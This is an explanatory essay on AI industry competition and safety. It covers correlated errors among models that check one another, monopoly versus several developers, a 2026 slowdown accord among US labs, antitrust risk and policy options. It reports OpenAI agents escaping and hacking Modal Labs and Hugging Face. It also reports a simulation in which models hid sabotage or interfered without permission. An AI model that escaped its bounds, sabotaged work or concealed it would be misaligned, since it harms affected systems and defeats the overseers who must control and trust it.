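AI companies increasingly use one model to check another. Lynch and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5.5 classify the transcripts of their tests. If both models miss the same kinds of mistakes, the checker won't catch them. Petri's scores have the same weakness, since an AI model assigns them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by about 14 points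 when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. When the best models from different companies are both wrong, they may therefore give the same wrong answer more often than weaker models do.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of the overlap in rejections is presumably legitimate, because a very weak applicant should rank low with every employer. But even when employers used models from different AI companies, applicants had much less of a second chance than the number of employers suggests.

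Chen found that all 67 AI models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of AI models fail together predicted only 2.1 percent. With only 17 such problems, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry as much information as

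$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent voters. By the same formula, three models would be worth about 1.7 independent voters, and no number of models could be worth more than 2.6. A handful of developers would thus provide most of the diversity that nine do.

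Shared errors can also come from flawed questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions and found that all four GPT and Claude models tested got the same six wrong. It lists flawed questions as one possible cause, along with shared biases from training. Kohli's items were also ambiguous enough that human annotators often disagreed about them.

When one model checks another, accuracy can matter more than which company made it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share $p$ of false claims and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

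$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

Pairing open-weight models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method of reading their judgements. If each model accepted 20 percent of false claims, the lower correlation would cut the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each model's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would cut it to 4.2 percent. In the real data, mixing families had a small and unreliable benefit. Shared mistakes fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent by one method but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent by another.

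These studies measure wrong answers to questions, which may be a poor guide to dangerous behaviour. In the laboratory simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that often hid its sabotage. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Yet all 12 models sometimes interfered without permission. Different companies can therefore produce models with different serious faults, even if the models share many smaller ones.

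### Staff who can leave

A safety researcher who objects to one company's decisions can join another, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. If there had been only one developer, he would have had to give up his objections or leave frontier work.

The freedom to leave gives staff some influence over their employers, but a company that loses a critic may become less careful. A group that leaves to found a more careful company also adds another competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. No study has measured whether the threat of losing staff raises safety investment by more than these departures reduce it.

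Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* speculates that DeepMind once hoped to do the opposite and gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could check their work without worrying about a race. But it adds that Google, DeepMind's owner, had since taken away much of the lab's independence. If the only careful developer comes under new control, its staff have no other careful developer to join.

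### What each extra developer costs

An agreement to slow down is harder to reach and enforce when there are more developers. Three companies form three pairs that must trust each other, while nine form 36. The agreement also has to include companies that are behind, since any left out could overtake those that slow down.

Each additional developer also adds a chance that someone will build a catastrophic system, unless all the systems would fail together. Correlated risk can intensify a race in Choi and colleagues' model, but here it limits the danger of having more developers. Shared errors therefore weaken one argument against having several developers as well as an argument for it. But companies with similar models may still make different decisions, and one may release a system that all the others have decided to hold back.

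Competition may also leave less money for safety research. CSET describes an "inverted-U" relationship between competition and innovation. Companies have little reason to innovate without rivals, but very strong competition leaves them too little profit to pay for research. Safety research could follow the same pattern, although CSET's evidence concerns innovation in general.

### One developer or several

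In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most advanced part of the industry to tend towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a lot, but serving each extra customer costs little, so the largest company has the lowest average cost.

Less competition could improve safety in some ways. A responsible company without competitors could give society time to understand and regulate its systems, and officials can watch a few developers more easily than many. A monopoly also tends to sell less at a higher price, which is usually a drawback but becomes a benefit if the product harms people other than its buyers.

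But a monopoly could also speed up AI development. It could use its profits to build larger models and its buying power to get scarce chips and researchers on good terms. Any fault in its model would affect every business that relied on it. The company could also use its wealth to influence the officials who regulate it. Vipra and Korinek therefore recommend keeping the market open to new companies and regulating the leading developers like public utilities, with required standards of safety and reliability.

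A monopolist can hold back a dangerous technology, but it may also hold back useful ones that threaten its profits. CSET gives the example of AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on long-distance calls in the United States. Its researchers invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but the company kept both off the market because it feared they would undermine its business. A single AI developer might likewise put its profits ahead of the public's safety.

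Narechania and Sitaraman worry about concentration at every stage of the AI supply chain. If the economy depends on one supplier, that supplier's failure can damage critical infrastructure, and a few very rich companies can gain too much influence over politics and public information. They also expect more competition to produce some safer products, such as AI applications that protect privacy better, if consumers want them. They prefer publicly owned alternatives and rules set in advance, such as requirements to serve all customers fairly, because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company's behaviour at a time. These measures address abuses of market power more directly than risks that customers do not care about.

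Goldstein and Salib reject the assumption that AI is becoming a monopoly. They point to cheap competitors six months behind the leaders. They add that user data now protects leaders less, because companies improve their models mainly by having them practise on problems in virtual environments. They suggest that governments leave market power in AI alone for now, because a little of it may encourage innovation.

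If they are right, a merger of the leading companies would not end the race for long. If the merged company stopped building stronger models, developers six months behind could catch up in half a year, although going further would cost them much more without a leader to follow. A lasting monopoly would probably need the government to restrict these followers too, including those abroad.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers what would happen if Western governments combined their countries' AGI work in one project. Western companies would no longer race each other, and spies would have fewer places to attack. The effect on the race with China is less certain. By pooling its chips, the West might gain a long enough lead that it could slow down. But China might respond by speeding up, and bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could slow the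 Western project anyway.

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a single project would be better overall. They tentatively conclude that it would be worse because it would concentrate too much power, but this conclusion depends heavily on who would control the project. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the same research organisation, Forethought, tentatively favours a project run jointly by several countries and includes a draft treaty.

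An industry could also have a single developer at one stage and several companies at others. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a forum post, describes an industry in which one company makes the chips, another collects data, a third trains the basic models, and so on. No company would have a direct rival to race, but each could slow development if it thought AI was becoming too dangerous. The present industry is far from this, since Google designs its own chips, trains its own models and sells the finished products. Another option is a single, closely supervised project that does only the first and most expensive stage of training. Private companies would then adapt its model and compete for customers. This would remove the race to train the largest model but keep product competition, including any pressure to cut the final safety tests.

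Hadshar and Davidson recommend working on safeguards that would help under either arrangement, instead of trying to make a single project more likely.

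## Slowing the race while keeping the companies separate

In 2026, the leading US developers tried to slow their race without merging. Their attempts are a rough practical test of whether product competition can weaken while structural competition stays the same. However, the companies mostly delayed training and research, and none of their joint commitments set a minimum time between finishing a model and releasing it.

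### From an accident to an accord

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Later that month, employees of several developers published their statement on pacing the frontier.

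On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

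1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its promises and report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

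Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei wrote that parts of the second were legally difficult and would need government support.

His rivals answered within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed soon afterwards, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening. Berkowitz doubted whether they all meant the same thing by "slow".

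David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science council, opposed giving the companies legal protection. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Two days later he said in an interview that making products safe was a basic duty, and that the companies should not trade it for relief from antitrust law or liability. He was open to audit standards if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report.

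Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that on 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI subsidiary for agreeing to slow down. The following week, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped again.

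The White House then took up part of the plan. On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Amodei wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

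The companies therefore have to hire auditors up to a month before anyone settles the minimum standards. If each company also picks and pays its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one, as New York drivers did with garages.

On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay, which disclosed the delay in training Anthropic's next model and the 14-day wait before the company uses a new model to improve later ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explained that the delay would run from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. He also proposed a federal law that would include a longer waiting period, which *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed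 limit* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives as 60 to 90 days.

*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's own ideas about pacing alongside Anthropic's. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

US antitrust law generally lets a company delay its own products, but competitors that agree to delay together risk breaking it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. Some are illegal "per se", meaning that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output usually fall into this group because they are so likely to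 harm buyers.

Suppose two bakeries that each bake 150 loaves a day agree to bake only 100. Bread becomes scarcer, and both can charge more. Now suppose two AI companies that each release four improved models a year agree to release two. Their customers get fewer improvements for the same subscription. In both cases, the sellers have agreed to supply less than they would if they were competing. If a court treated the AI agreement as a limit on output, it would not consider whether the delay had made anyone safer.

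For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement does substantial harm. The companies can then show that it has benefits, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. In a case about AI, the plaintiff might argue that the companies could have exchanged their test results without delaying any product.

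Safety may not count as a benefit even then. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding with a race-to-the-bottom argument, that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided, in the Sherman Act, that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not party to any sale. But he expects a company's lawyers to worry about years of litigation whatever the result.

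Under the rule of reason, companies would also find it easiest to defend cooperation on faults that competition already gives them a reason to fix, and hardest to defend cooperation on externalities. If a joint standard stops chatbots from inventing account balances, the companies can say that customers get a better product. But a standard that stops a model from helping someone build a weapon mostly benefits people outside the market.

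The European Union has a similar conflict in its law, which Hua and Belfield examine in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes agreements to limit "technical development". A slowdown pact fits that description closely. The article exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
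- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that it does not need.
- It leaves substantial competition in the market.

Shared safety research could meet these conditions fairly easily. Companies that agreed to slow research would have to show that the delay promotes progress overall, perhaps because it could prevent a disaster that would set the technology back further.

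### Sharing results and agreeing on dates

The legal risk depends on how much each company still decides for itself. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) describes several kinds of cooperation, from sharing accident reports to pausing development together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett offer the most detailed pause proposal. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes when the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level.

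The table orders the main options from least to most risky under US law. The ratings for the three kinds of pause follow Felstead. The other two ratings are inferences from the same principles.

| Arrangement | What each company still decides alone | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Each company pauses by itself** | Everything | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Companies share test results and accident reports** | What to build and when to release it | Fairly low if they leave out prices, plans and release dates |
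| **Companies adopt common safety tests** | When to release a model that passes | Moderate, and higher if the tests keep smaller rivals out |
| **Each company contracts with the same auditor, who can order pauses** | Its plans, until its own or a rival's model fails | Substantial, but easier to defend than a direct pact |
| **Companies agree directly on pauses or release dates** | Little about timing | High, with a danger of per se illegality |

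An effective pause needs a firm commitment, a way to check that everyone has stopped, and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A vague promise is legally safer, but rivals have little reason to believe it.

Uncertainty about the law may already have weakened safety work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that they may have feared attention from regulators if they gave each other access to unreleased ones. Felstead also warns that the risk of scrutiny can deter useful cooperation even if a court would eventually allow it.

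Fudenberg and Koh found that a slowdown is easier to sustain when companies learn of each other's progress quickly, but rivals who exchange their unreleased results directly take a legal risk. An evaluator who works inside both companies could partly get around this problem by confirming that each is keeping its own public promises. METR, a non-profit evaluator, is in that position. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI named METR as one of four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). If METR began telling each company how far ahead the other was, the arrangement would look more like the shared auditor in the table.

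### The subscribers' lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic* may show how courts treat such cooperation. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing its own progress for safety. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

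The plaintiffs' evidence comes almost entirely from public statements. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs cite this request as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait as proof of intent. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

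The companies' open requests for permission have therefore become evidence against them. A company might talk less about safety in public to avoid a similar suit, although public commitments are easier for outsiders to check.

Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, describes the plaintiffs' theory of a "quality-adjusted overcharge", in which subscribers pay the same price for a product that has improved less than it would have under competition. If a slowdown makes a $20-a-month subscription worth 10 percent less, the overcharge is $24 a year. The law triples the damages to $72, so ten million subscribers could claim $720 million.

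To prove the 10 percent, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. They concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected the products, since it dates from September and development takes months. The agreement's terms are also a weak point. The leaders publicly endorsed slower progress, but a court may want to know how much slower, and what each company gave up in return for the others' promises.

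The companies' first responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December. No court has ruled on the plaintiffs' claims, but the suit still makes coordination harder for any company that has to explain the risk to its investors.

### A safe harbour or a moat

Felstead wants a "safe harbour", a rule that protects specified kinds of cooperation from antitrust claims. Congress could build one from existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary pauses that reduce a specific risk. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks, and Congress could create a similar exemption for sharing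 information about dangers from AI models.

Regulators could also act without Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests new ones that cover AI safety. Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal in advance. Neither new guidelines nor an advance review would stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, or state attorneys general, from suing.

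Critics think the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In October, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 reports that the companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which is much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

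In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow it, and he does not think the industry should police itself. An agreement to slow down can serve both safety and profit. If every company cuts its research by a fifth, the public gets more time to prepare, the companies save money, and the leader keeps its lead. An outsider cannot tell from the agreement's terms which of these purposes the companies had in mind.

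A slowdown could also hurt the leaders. If it binds only them, developers six months behind will catch up. It protects the leaders if it also binds the followers, or if it comes with expensive rules. A compliance programme that costs $50 million a year takes 0.5 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but half at one that earns $100 million. An exemption that covered the leaders' conversations without giving them any power over smaller rivals would therefore do much less to protect them from competition.

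Tom Wheeler and Blair Levin, two former officials of the US communications regulator, take a middle position. They want companies to develop common safety standards under government supervision while continuing to compete. Supervision answers part of Karpf's objection, because the leading company no longer sets the rules. It also reduces the legal problem if the standards cover how to test and each company chooses its own release date. But companies can still race to be the first to meet the standard.

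### How much time a slowdown can buy

Sacks and the plaintiffs in *Buist* would both allow each company to slow down alone, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than a call for everyone to slow down, because a leader that waits alone gives up part of its lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead.

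A delay by one company alone does less for the public. In Gan's model, one careful lab out of three achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would. The record so far does not show that Anthropic's rivals followed its example. OpenAI paused training twice, but both pauses followed accidents at OpenAI and came before Anthropic disclosed its delay.

Even if every US company slowed down, their lead over Chinese developers would limit how long they could do so without falling behind. Amodei wrote in September that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states without losing it. In November he estimated that US models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is six months and US companies halve their speed while Chinese developers keep their pace, the Chinese developers catch up after a year. By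 then, the slowdown has delayed US progress by six months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but add up to the same six-month delay. The lead could last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying US research, or if export controls on chips hold them back.

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and a slowdown in democracies alone might provide six months of that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of AI's benefits. They disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is, since extra months are enough only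 if researchers can solve it in that time.

### Comparing the instruments

Each of the main policies affects a different part of the race.

| Policy | Race to release | Capability race | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common safety standards** | Sets a minimum, above which companies can still race | Little effect unless the standards cover training and internal use | Unchanged, though small companies find compliance harder |
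| **Government approval before release** | Strong effect, because no company can skip the tests | Little effect on internal models | Slow or costly approval could keep new companies out |
| **Liability** | Makes an unsafe early release less profitable | Weak until a model harms an outsider | Unchanged, though large claims could bankrupt small companies |
| **Waiting period before release** | Guarantees time for tests | May hide progress from rivals for longer | Unchanged |
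| **Waiting period before use in AI research** | Little direct effect | Slows it directly, but only in part | Unchanged |
| **Merger of the leading companies** | Ends it among the merged companies | Ends it among the merged companies | Falls |

Common standards are the option closest to the White House accord. They let customers and insurers compare companies, and they limit how far a careless company can fall behind good practice. Gan expects most of the race to continue under them because they don't regulate speed. Amodei wants the federal standards to be a minimum that individual states can exceed. A company could then face several sets of rules, but states could still require more if the federal standard were weak.

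Government approval has the strongest direct effect on release racing. In the 30 percent example from Choi and colleagues' model, each company earns more when both must test than when both rush, so a binding rule could benefit the companies too. In June, Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

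The US government did something similar in the summer of 2026, without a settled procedure, when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and then made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers. These interventions slowed releases at two rival companies without merging them or requiring an agreement between them. They are the best evidence from 2026 that a government can slow product competition without changing structural competition, but they do not show that either company used the time for extra safety work.

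Fortune (2026) reported that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. That makes it harder for a company to trust that its rivals will have to wait too. If officials took two months to approve one company's model and four to approve its rival's, they would give the first company a two-month head start. Companies might also rush their work before applying, since the first to apply would probably be the first to sell.

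Sacks prefers liability to an approval system because it lets each company decide when to release. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) compares Sacks's position with the EU's strict liability rules, which take effect on 9 December. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. Amodei also wants to keep liability but would base it on fault, so that a company pays if it did not take reasonable care. A race could lower that standard, because if every developer tests for a week, a week may start to look reasonable, although courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as careful enough.

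Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but cannot ensure safety by itself. Choi and colleagues' model supports them, because companies in the model can still race when the law sets liability at the right level for a single company.

The effect of a waiting period depends on what it delays. If it delays only public release, a company can still use the model internally. Embedded evaluators would then have to report on the model so that rivals could still see the company's progress.

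A delay before a company uses a new model in its own research targets the capability race instead. In the earlier example of a developer that produces a new internal model every eight weeks, Anthropic's 14-day wait would cut the number of models per year by about a fifth. If the developer made no progress while it waited, the proposed legal minimum of 60 days would cut the number from 6.5 a year to 3.1, and a 90-day wait would cut it to 2.5. Enforcement would be difficult because a company might call a new model a minor update that does not advance the frontier.

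A law that imposes any of these delays avoids most of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead points out, companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring, even if they all slow down at once. Legislation takes longer than a private agreement, but it also binds companies that would have refused to sign one.

A merger would do the most to end the race, but regulators can block a merger that would substantially lessen competition, and they would probably try to block one between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If they allowed it, the new company could delay its products for as long as it liked, because a single company cannot conspire with itself. Three separate companies that agreed on the same delay could face triple damages. Without a safe harbour or a law on timing, antitrust law therefore makes it easier for one large company to slow down than for three smaller ones to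 do so together.
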